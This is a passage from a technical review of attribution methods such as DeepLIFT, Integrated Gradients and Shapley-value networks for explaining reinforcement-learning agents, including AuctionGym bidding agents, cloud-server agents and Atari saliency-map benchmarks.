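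To explain behaviour, the first network receives a state with some features hidden and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. It cannot distinguish states that differ only in their hidden features, so its best prediction is the average of the policy's probabilities over those states, which is the quantity the Shapley formula uses. A second network takes the complete state and an action, and returns a score for every feature. It is trained on random subsets of features to make the scores in each subset add up to the change in probability from knowing those features. With the right weighting of subsets, the best solution is the Shapley values. FastSVERL then divides any remaining completeness gap equally among the features. Explaining outcomes requires another network, which estimates the reward if the agent saw only part of the current state but all of every other state.

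The largest test used a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 36 features and at least 280 billion states. The first network needed about 1.2 million training updates and the second about 0.7 million. Versions with 24 and 30 features needed similar numbers of updates. After training, explaining a state and action takes one forward pass through the second network.

Beechey and Şimşek didn't record running times, so FastSVERL can't be compared directly with DeepLIFT in seconds. But even if each update used only one state, FastSVERL's 1.9 million updates would be almost four times the 500,000 rows that Integrated Gradients needs for 10,000 states with 50 steps. FastSVERL is therefore more attractive for explaining the same policy many times. If the policy changes, FastSVERL's networks also need more training. In a small version of Mastermind, replacing the first network with single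 randomly drawn states that match the known features halved the total training.

The accuracy of the explanations for the large version, which has 36 features, is uncertain because Beechey and Şimşek could only check that training had converged. In the small version, which has 8 features and 53 states, they could calculate the exact values, and the mean squared error fell below 0.01. That limit allows a typical error of up to 0.1, which would be large for an action probability, though the real errors may be much smaller.

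They also name continuous states as a challenge, because it is hard to estimate how often the agent visits each region. AuctionGym has continuous contexts but avoids this difficulty, because its features are independent and the simulator can generate the missing ones.

### A choice in the middle of the calculation

AuctionGym picks an advertisement using argmax, which returns the position of the largest number in a list, while max returns the number itself. For expected values of 10 and 15 cents, argmax gives 2 and max gives 15. If the second value rises to 15.1, max rises too, but argmax is still 2. The gradient of argmax is therefore 0 everywhere except at ties, where it is undefined.

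This is easy to avoid when argmax is the last step, as in an agent that takes the action with the highest score, because one can explain the scores instead. In AuctionGym, however, argmax comes before the policy network, which needs the chosen advertisement's value and conversion probability to set the bid.

A switch of advertisement doesn't by itself make the bid jump, because the two advertisements have equal expected values at the point where the agent switches. The jump occurs because the policy network shades them differently. Suppose advertisement A is worth 200 cents with a 10% chance of conversion, and B is worth 50 cents with a chance that rises from 20% to 60% as a context feature x goes from 0 to 1. The network uses a factor of 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B:

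| x | Chosen advertisement | Expected value | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 20 cents | 10 cents |
| Just below 0.5 | A | 20 cents | 10 cents |
| Just above 0.5 | B | 20 cents | 12 cents |
| 1 | B | 30 cents | 18 cents |

The bid rises by 8 cents. The gradient is 0 in the first half of the path and 12 in the second, so Integrated Gradients averages it to 6 and attributes 6 cents to x. The missing 2 cents come from the jump from 10 to 12. Adding steps doesn't help, because the jump happens at a single point and doesn't affect the gradient on either side.

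### The two substitutes for argmax

Chrysopoulos considered training a new model to imitate the choice of advertisement without argmax. He decided against it because every new simulation would need another model, and a smooth imitation would produce advertisement values that aren't in the catalogue and that the policy network had never seen.

His first substitute calculates the expected value of every advertisement, takes the maximum, and divides it by the winning advertisement's value. This recovers the winner's conversion probability, so the policy network receives the same two inputs as before, apart from rounding. Gradients can now reach the context through the probability. The advertisement's value still enters as a constant, so no feature gets credit for changing it.

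Taking a maximum can also cause problems for DeepLIFT. In the example, the highest expected value rises from 20 to 30 cents, while B's expected value rises from 10 to 30. Software that uses the maximum's plain gradient at the input attributes B's full rise of 20 cents to x, although the maximum rises by only 10. Integrated Gradients correctly attributes 10 cents to x, because B doesn't affect the maximum in the first half of the line from the baseline to the input. Shrikumar and colleagues leave open how DeepLIFT should treat a maximum beyond using its gradient.

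The second substitute applies softmax to the expected values, which gives each advertisement a weight between 0 and 1. The forward pass uses the real argmax instead of these weights, so the agent's bid stays the same. The backward pass uses the gradient of the softmax, so some credit also flows through the choice of advertisement.

Using softmax instead of the maximum made the scores more complete but less faithful. DeepLIFT's completeness error fell from as much as 0.1 to around 0.01, but the scores agreed less well with the perturbation test. The improvement may be less than tenfold, because 0.1 is a worst case and 0.01 is only an order of magnitude. Chrysopoulos suggests several reasons for the loss of faithfulness.

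One is the mismatch between the forward and backward passes, which is easy to check. Suppose B is the chosen advertisement and its expected value rises by 1 cent. The agent still chooses B, so the value it passes to the policy network stays at 50 cents. The softmax gradient instead implies that this value moves away from A's 200 cents, by an amount that depends on B's lead and on the currency unit:

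| B's lead over A | Implied change, softmax of cents | Implied change, softmax of dollars | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | −29.5 cents | −0.37 cents | 0 |
| 5 cents | −1.0 cents | −0.37 cents | 0 |
| 20 cents | almost 0 | −0.37 cents | 0 |

When money is measured in cents, the gradient gives large false effects near ties. Switching to dollars makes the false effect much the same however far ahead B is. The explanation therefore depends on the currency unit as well as the agent.

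Chrysopoulos also points out that the agents never trained with softmax, and says their conversion probabilities could therefore take arbitrary values as long as they led to the right choice. This isn't quite right, because the agents learn those probabilities from actual conversions. But how sharply softmax favours the highest-scoring action is arbitrary, because it depends on whether the scores are in cents or dollars, which makes no difference to argmax.

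Another of his reasons is that the jump violates DeepLIFT's assumption that units behave almost linearly. But both versions have the same forward pass and therefore the same jump, so the jump alone can't explain why softmax did worse.

His remaining suggestion, that the maximum leaves out noise by ignoring changes in the advertisement's value, is more convincing. If the agent picks the same advertisement at the baseline and the input, its value hasn't changed and the correct contribution is 0. The maximum gives 0, while softmax generally doesn't. If the agent picks different advertisements, the maximum misses a real effect that softmax can include. Scoring these two groups of auctions separately would test the explanation, but he reports only combined results.

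A user who accepts two explanations instead of one needs neither substitute. The first explanation holds the chosen advertisement fixed and explains the bid for it. The second explains the choice, using the difference between the expected values of the chosen advertisement and its rival. In the example, B's expected value minus A's rises from −10 to 10 cents, and the explanation attributes the whole 20-cent increase to x. Neither the bid nor the difference jumps, so DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients can explain both.

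### When the decision is random

An AuctionGym agent makes two kinds of random draw in each auction. The first, called Thompson sampling, adds noise to the conversion model before the agent chooses an advertisement, so that it sometimes tries one that looks slightly worse and learns from the result. The agent then draws its shading factor from the policy's bell curve.

Chrysopoulos removed the noise from the agent's choice of advertisement before explaining it. The choice without noise differed from the actual choice in 4.1% of auctions with 5 context features, 2.9% with 20 and 3.8% with 50, so roughly one explanation in 30 is for an advertisement the agent didn't pick. This mismatch hardly matters in an average over thousands of auctions, but anyone explaining a single auction should check which advertisement the agent chose. The mismatch would matter more for agents that are still training,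 because they explore more.

Randomly drawing the shading factor seems to matter even less. Its standard deviation averaged about 0.01, most of which is a fixed minimum in the code, and never exceeded 0.0134. Explaining the bid the agent drew gave better results on the perturbation test than explaining the mean bid. Chrysopoulos had expected the opposite, given how little the draw varied and because the mean bid doesn't contain this noise.

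The noise should have made no difference to most explanations. Suppose the agent picks the same advertisement at the baseline and the input, its expected value rises from 10 to 15 cents, and one feature causes two thirds of the rise and another causes the rest. With a factor of 0.6, the bid rises by 3 cents and the features get scores of 2 and 1. With a randomly drawn factor of 0.62, the bid rises by 3.1 cents and they get 2.07 and 1.03. After rescaling, the scores are 0.67 and 0.33 in both cases, because the draw changes only the slope that all the features share, which rescaling removes.

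The improvement must therefore come from auctions where the advertisement changes, from the perturbation test or from chance. Repeating both versions with several sets of random draws would help show which. Until someone does this, the mean bid seems the better choice, because it always gives the same explanation for the same auction.

Randomness can also smooth out the jump. With Thompson sampling, an agent near a tie picks A in some draws and B in others, so its average bid rises gradually from 10 to 12 cents as B becomes more likely. Integrated Gradients could account for that whole rise if it had the gradient of the average bid. Averaging the gradients from many draws isn't enough, because each draw still has a jump that its gradient doesn't capture.

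### Combining explanations of many decisions

To describe the agent as a whole, Chrysopoulos averages the absolute values of the rescaled attributions, so that positive and negative scores can't cancel. The price is that features with quite different effects can look identical. Each of these three is 2 above its baseline in one auction and 2 below it in another:

| Effect of the feature | Score when above | Score when below | Mean absolute score | Mean multiplier |
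|---|---|---|---|---|
| High values raise the bid | 3 | −3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| High values lower the bid | −3 | 3 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Both extremes raise the bid | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The last column shows a simple way to keep the direction. DeepLIFT already calculates a multiplier for each feature before multiplying it by the feature's distance from the baseline, and the average gradient in Integrated Gradients serves the same purpose. Reporting the signed averages of these values beside the absolute scores would distinguish all three features with almost no extra computation.

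Losing the sign also makes the features harder to rank. Weights of 1 and −1.02 are far apart, but their absolute values are almost equal. Chrysopoulos estimates that this doubles the chance of a near tie, which is correct for independent weights drawn from the same distribution centred on 0. The extra near ties lower his total ordering score even when the explanation is good.

Rescaling also has a drawback: it gives every auction the same influence, even those where the bid barely differs from the baseline bid. Suppose two features score 8 and 2 cents in one auction, and 0.01 and 0.04 cents in another. Their plain averages are about 4 and 1 cents, so the first feature is clearly ahead. Rescaled to add up to 1, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2 in the first auction and 0.2 and 0.8 in the second, so the features tie. The plain average is better for finding which features move the most money, and the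 rescaled average is better for finding which matter in a typical auction.

The perturbation test should use the same weighting as the explanations. Chrysopoulos describes taking absolute values of the changes in the bid but doesn't mention rescaling them for each auction. If he didn't rescale them, auctions with large changes count for more in the test than in the attributions. Even if both measured every auction correctly, the test would then rank the first feature in this example well ahead, while the attributions show a tie.

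## What studies in simulated environments have found

In Chrysopoulos's perturbation test in AuctionGym, DeepLIFT had the best average score across all 15 agents at every dataset size, ahead of Integrated Gradients and of DeepSHAP with 10 baselines. He gives the scores only in charts and notes that they varied a lot between context sizes, so it is hard to judge how large DeepLIFT's lead was.

### Why DeepLIFT came out ahead

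Chrysopoulos suggests that DeepLIFT did well because the agents' networks are shallow, which makes DeepLIFT's simplifying assumptions more likely to hold. That could explain why it did as well as Integrated Gradients, but not why it did better, because the two methods' scores should be closer in shallower networks.

The lead could instead come from the maximum that replaced argmax in the model being explained. Suppose the agent chooses advertisement A for the first 80% of the line from the baseline to the input, and B for the rest. The bid for A rises by 2 cents per unit of x₁ and the bid for B by 6 cents per unit of x₂, and both features rise by 1 unit. The bids are equal where the agent switches, so the maximum does not jump.

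| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| DeepLIFT, using the maximum's gradient at the input | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Effect of a small change at the input, per unit | 0 | 6 | |

The bid actually rises by 2.8 cents, so Integrated Gradients gives the correct difference from the baseline and DeepLIFT does not. But DeepLIFT would do better on a perturbation test with small changes, because the agent keeps choosing B and only x₂ matters. If this happened often in AuctionGym, DeepLIFT's better score would partly reflect an error that suits the test.

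DeepLIFT's lead could also be luck, and Chrysopoulos reports no significance test. Agents in the same simulation compete with one another, so the five simulations are the closest to independent repetitions. If the two methods were equally good, DeepLIFT would still win all five about 3% of the time and at least four about 19% of the time. Testing the same agents on more auctions wouldn't solve this problem, but training new agents with different random seeds would. Chrysopoulos limits his conclusion to global explanations and says it doesn't show which method explains a single bid better.

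### More features and more data

DeepLIFT's total ordering score fell at every dataset size as the number of features rose from 5 to 50, partly because the score expected by chance also fell. Chrysopoulos measured top-k recall on 50,000 auctions and found that it was steadier, and very high for the smallest groups of top features.

Recall is probably high for small groups because the most important features are easier to tell apart. If an advertisement has 50 weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, the largest two typically differ in size by about 0.35, but neighbours in the middle of the ranking differ by only about 0.03. DeepLIFT can therefore find the leading features even when it gets much of the remaining order wrong. Guessing can't explain the high recall, because it would give the smallest groups the lowest recall.

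More data hardly improved the average score, especially with many features. Increasing the number of auctions from 1,000 to 50,000 reduces the random error in each feature's average attribution by a factor of seven, so that error probably wasn't the main problem. More auctions don't remove the noise that random shading factors add to the perturbation test, or a mismatch between the test's baseline and DeepLIFT's. Chrysopoulos ran the test on a separate set of auctions and doesn't report whether that set grew. If that set stayed small, its random error would have limited the score.

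He then applied DeepLIFT to the conversion model alone and compared the scores with the simulator's true weights, one advertisement at a time. The ordering again got worse with more features, but the results varied much less between agents, and top-k recall was high even with little data. This is expected for a logistic regression, where DeepLIFT's scores are proportional to the learned weights. Most of the remaining ranking errors probably come from what the agents learned, not from DeepLIFT.

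### Thirty advertisements

Increasing each agent's catalogue from 12 advertisements to 30, with 40 context features, made training unstable. Chrysopoulos gave the agents 50,000 auctions per iteration instead of 10,000, but only one of the three learned a stable policy. Its explanations scored much better on the perturbation test than the other two agents' explanations. He concludes that DeepLIFT gives meaningful explanations when an agent has learned a stable policy and otherwise fails, though he thinks his simplified model may have contributed to the failures.

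Chrysopoulos acknowledges that it should still be possible to explain a bad policy faithfully. He suspects that the unstable agents still chose advertisements partly at random. The model he explained leaves out that randomness, but the agent he tested includes it. Suppose two random draws for the same context lead to different advertisements in 30% of auctions, and the bids then differ by 5 cents. The perturbation test would show an average change of about 1.5 cents for every feature, including those the agent ignores, and smaller real effects would be hard to see.

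A larger catalogue also makes the features harder to rank. The global ranking for bids averages over all the advertisements an agent chooses, and each advertisement has its own weights. If those weights come from a standard normal distribution, their absolute values have a standard deviation of 0.60 for one advertisement. Averaging over 12 equally common advertisements reduces the standard deviation to 0.17, and averaging over 30 reduces it to 0.11. The features therefore have almost equal average importance for an agent that keeps trying its whole catalogue, and are easier to rank once an agent has settled on a few advertisements.

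To test both explanations, one could count how often each agent chose each advertisement and how often its random choice differed from its choice without noise. Chrysopoulos made the second count for the smaller catalogue but doesn't report it for the larger one. With only three agents, the stable agent would also have a one in three chance of getting the best explanations by luck.

### Agents that rent cloud servers

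Małota, Koperek and Funika (2023), in *Towards understanding of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents used in Cloud Resource Management*, applied Integrated Gradients to agents that add and remove virtual machines in a simulated cloud. Each agent observes seven measurements, including processor use, memory use and how long jobs have been waiting. It can do nothing, or add or remove a small, medium or large machine. Its reward is the negative of its total cost, which is $0.20 per machine per hour plus a small penalty for every second a job is delayed.

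In one example, an agent removed a large machine although the processors were busy, jobs were waiting and few machines were running. Integrated Gradients attributed the decision mainly to high processor use, which should have been a reason to keep the machine. Małota and colleagues use this example to show how attributions can help a developer find a fault. This seems a good use of the method, because the developer then knows to check how the agent responds to processor use.

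Another agent decided to remove a machine when nearly all the available machines were running and the other measurements were close to 0, which the researchers considered sensible. Integrated Gradients gave almost all the credit to the number of machines. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the agent relied on that number, because the researchers don't state their baseline. If the baseline was all zeros, the other measurements were almost equal to their baseline values and would have received scores near 0 however the agent used them.

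Małota and colleagues also averaged absolute attributions over hundreds of decisions. One agent relied mainly on three of its seven measurements, and another mainly on one. A third agent received the last 15 time steps as input. Before training, its attributions were spread over many measurements and time steps, but by the end of training they were concentrated on three measurements in the three most recent steps. The researchers suggest that a smaller network with a shorter history would be enough.

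The only check on the scores was to remove one measurement with a very low score, the recent waiting time, and train the agent again. The new agent performed about as well and had nearly the same attributions for the other measurements. But this shows only that an agent can perform well without the measurement. The original agent might have used it, and the new one might have relied instead on the total waiting time, which contains similar information. Shuffling the recent waiting times while keeping the original agent fixed would be a more direct test. Removing a high-scoring measurement would also show whether performance falls as expected.

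### A common set of tests

These studies are hard to compare because each uses its own environment and its own way of checking explanations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that researchers evaluate explanations on everything from toy control problems to healthcare data, and calls for benchmarks with standard environments and measures.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, provide one that runs DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients on the same trained policies. It has six environments:

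| Environment | Size of the observation | Actions | Recorded decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 4 | 2 | 125,228 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 4 | 219,392 |
| Flappy Bird | 12 | 2 | 129,248 |
| Dunk City Dynasty, a basketball game | 520 | 52 | 18,889 |
| Breakout | 3 × 84 × 84 pixels | 4 | 3,776 |
| Pong | 3 × 84 × 84 pixels | 6 | 4,000 |

The first three use networks with three fully connected layers and ReLUs, similar to the small networks on which Rescale and Integrated Gradients nearly agree. Four of the benchmark's measures track how much the agent's output changes when one replaces or disturbs the features with the highest or lowest scores. A fifth tracks whether similar observations get similar explanations.

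A test that replaces features with zeros, the example Xiong and colleagues give, favours attributions that use a baseline of zeros. That baseline is reasonable in Cart Pole, a balancing task where zeros are neutral. In the basketball game, however, part of the observation consists of player IDs, and an ID of 0 doesn't mean that a player is absent. The network also uses each ID to look up a list of numbers, so the ID itself has no gradient. A user of DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients has to compute scores for the looked-up numbers and add them together.

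Xiong and colleagues also test their own method, TabularSHAP, which trains a set of decision trees to imitate the agent and then computes Shapley values for the trees. Its score depends on how well the trees imitate the agent as well as on how good the explanation is. It also matters that they chose the tests themselves, as DeepLIFT's developers did in their experiments.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* found DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients nearly equally faithful on its delivery-route policies, which also gives some reason to doubt the lead that Chrysopoulos reports.

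### Saliency maps for Atari agents

For agents that play video games, researchers usually show attributions as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the highest scores. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes maps made with Integrated Gradients and maps that highlight whole objects. Two studies compared several kinds of saliency map on Atari agents. Neither included DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients, but their results show how much such comparisons depend on the test.

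Huber, Limmer and André (2022) tested five methods that change parts of the image and measure how the output changes, in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They trained agents on Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. Each agent's network estimates a Q-value for every action, which is the expected reward for taking that action. The test starts with an image of black or random pixels and restores the original pixels in order of their saliency scores, 84 at a time. A good saliency map should make the Q-value rise quickly.

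One of the methods, Occlusion Sensitivity, covers small squares of the image with a single colour. These are its average results over 1,000 Pac-Man states, where higher is better:

| Map | Test starting from black | Test starting from random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each version does well in one test and worse than a random map in the other, even though Huber and colleagues had tuned the settings of every method for both tests, using 4,918 combinations. Grey probably suits the random pixels because their average is a medium grey. The colour of the squares has the same role as a baseline, so here too the baseline matters more than the method.

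They also found that the best method depends on what one wants to explain. A Q-value reflects both how good the current situation is and how good the action is. To isolate the effect of the action, they subtracted the average Q-value over all actions. SARFA, a method designed to explain the choice of action, did best on this difference when the test started from a black image. In the Pac-Man saliency maps they looked at, SARFA never highlighted the on-screen score, although the other methods often did. The score is a strong sign of how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose the next move.

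Another of their checks replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that hardly changes can't be showing what the agent learned. One popular method, Noise Sensitivity, changed little when they randomised the output layer, because it measures changes in all the Q-values together. It improved greatly when they made it measure changes only in the chosen action's Q-value.

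This check would be misleading for some AuctionGym bids. When the agent chooses the same advertisement throughout, the policy network doesn't affect the rescaled scores, so randomising that network would leave even a good explanation unchanged. Randomising the conversion model should change the explanation.

Helmboldt (2022), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis from Hamburg, tested maps during actual games of Breakout. In every frame, the program erased the pixels with the highest scores before the agent chose its move. The test looks for the smallest share of pixels that reduces the game score to 5% of its usual level. One agent usually scored 38 points and the other 380:

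| Method | Pixels erased, weaker agent | Pixels erased, stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Plain gradient | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb segments | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| LIME, Quickshift segments | Not reached by 10% | 1.4% |
| Grad-CAM | Not reached by 10% | 2.7% |
| SmoothGrad | Not reached by 10% | Not reached by 10% |

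Like DeepLIFT, LRP passes scores backwards through the layers with its own rules, so its success is mildly encouraging for DeepLIFT. The small differences in the table mean little, because the agent played only one game for each method and each amount of erasure. With SmoothGrad, the weaker agent sometimes scored twice as much as usual, and a curve that varies this much can fall below 5% by chance. LRP's result for the stronger agent is more convincing, because the score stayed near 0 as the program erased more pixels.

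The gradient-based methods, including LRP, mostly highlighted the ball, the paddle and the lower bricks. RISE and LIME, which change parts of the image, highlighted the upper bricks. Erasing only those bricks ruined the agents' play, even though the ball and paddle were still visible. Helmboldt concludes that the agents rely on these bricks in a way no human player would, and recommends using LRP and RISE together.

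Alternatively, the agent may play badly because erasing different bricks from frame to frame produces images it never saw in training. Removing the bricks from the game itself would help show which explanation is right.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, argue that researchers draw conclusions from saliency maps that the maps can't support. A map shows how the output responds to changes in pixels, but people use it to make claims about objects and intentions, such as that an agent is aiming at a gap in a wall. Many explanations of the agent's behavior could fit the same bright patch, and readers tend to choose the one that would be true of a human player.

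One survey collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence, and none of those were among the 21 claims based on gradients. Some claims could not be tested, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

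Atrey and colleagues propose stating each claim in a falsifiable form that names the highlighted objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the resulting behaviour. The experimenter then changes the state of the game and lets the game draw the new image, which avoids the unnatural images produced by erasing or blurring pixels. Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a version of several Atari games in which the experimenter can set the position of every object.

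Atrey and colleagues' best-known example comes from Breakout, where a player can dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around behind them. In the original game state, the saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which seems to support the popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. To test this, they shifted the bricks sideways, and also mirrored them with and without the ball and paddle. If the claim were right, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel, but it didn't reliably do so. They conclude that neither the tunnel nor its position relative to the ball and paddle explains the original pattern.

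The experiments covered plain gradients, a method that blurs parts of the image, and one that masks whole objects. They didn't cover DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients, but the objection applies to those methods too, because completeness doesn't show whether the agent recognises a tunnel.

However, a failed test doesn't show that the map misrepresented the network. The agent might have learned to respond to a gap in one particular place. A faithful map would then highlight that gap and not its mirror image, but the claim about tunnels would still be false. Huber and colleagues make the related criticism that the procedure can't distinguish a faulty map from a human misreading of a good one. They also point out that the procedure takes a lot of human effort, because someone has to write and check each claim.

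Some claims pass this kind of test. Małota and colleagues describe an experiment by Mott and others on Atari agents with an attention map, which shows the parts of the image the network weights most heavily. The researchers put an enemy on the screen at an unexpected time and place. The agent attended to it and reacted correctly, which is much better evidence than a bright patch around an enemy that always appears in the same spot.

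The main reply to the objection is that attributions can still help researchers choose which experiments to run, and Atrey and colleagues accept this when they call saliency maps an exploratory tool. How much they help depends on how long the experiments take. For a bidding agent with 50 features, changing each feature in turn takes so little time that researchers don't need attributions to decide where to start. A ranking helps more when they want to test the 1,225 pairs of features or the 19,600 groups of three, or when an experiment requires training a new agent. It is also worth testing a few features with low scores, because both DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients can give 0 to a feature that matters, as they do for the larger input of the min function.

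### An intervention test for a bidding agent

AuctionGym is well suited to tests that change one feature at a time, because the context stays realistic after the change. For example, if feature 7 has the highest average score for an agent and its multipliers are mostly positive, one could test whether the agent has learned to expect more conversions when feature 7 is high, and therefore bids more.

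The experimenter first picks a feature with a low score, say feature 31, to compare with feature 7. The simulator then generates 10,000 new auctions and a copy of each in which only feature 7 has a new random value. The trained agent bids on both versions, using the same random numbers to choose its advertisement and shading factor, so a feature that the agent ignores changes the bid by exactly 0. The experimenter then repeats the procedure with feature 31.

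The relevant measure is the change in the bid divided by the change in the feature, averaged separately for auctions where the advertisement stays the same and auctions where it switches. If the claim is right, the average is clearly positive when the advertisement stays the same, and feature 7 has a larger effect than feature 31. If the average is near 0, or if feature 31 has just as much effect, the claim is wrong. If feature 7 matters only when the advertisement switches, the agent uses it to choose which advertisement to show, not to decide how much that advertisement is worth.

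A more demanding test sets the simulator's true weight for feature 7 to 0 for every advertisement, which makes the feature useless for predicting conversions. The existing agent would give the same bids for the same contexts as before, because it has no access to the simulator's weights. A new agent trained under the changed rules should learn to ignore the feature, and the feature's attribution should fall close to 0. If it doesn't, the new agent's learned weights will show whether the agent failed to ignore the feature or the explanation is wrong. Comparing the two agents' profits under the new rules would also show how much profit is lost by continuing to rely on feature 7, which neither DeepLIFT nor Integrated Gradients can measure. The experimenter would need to train several agents with different random seeds, because some agents learn much better than others.
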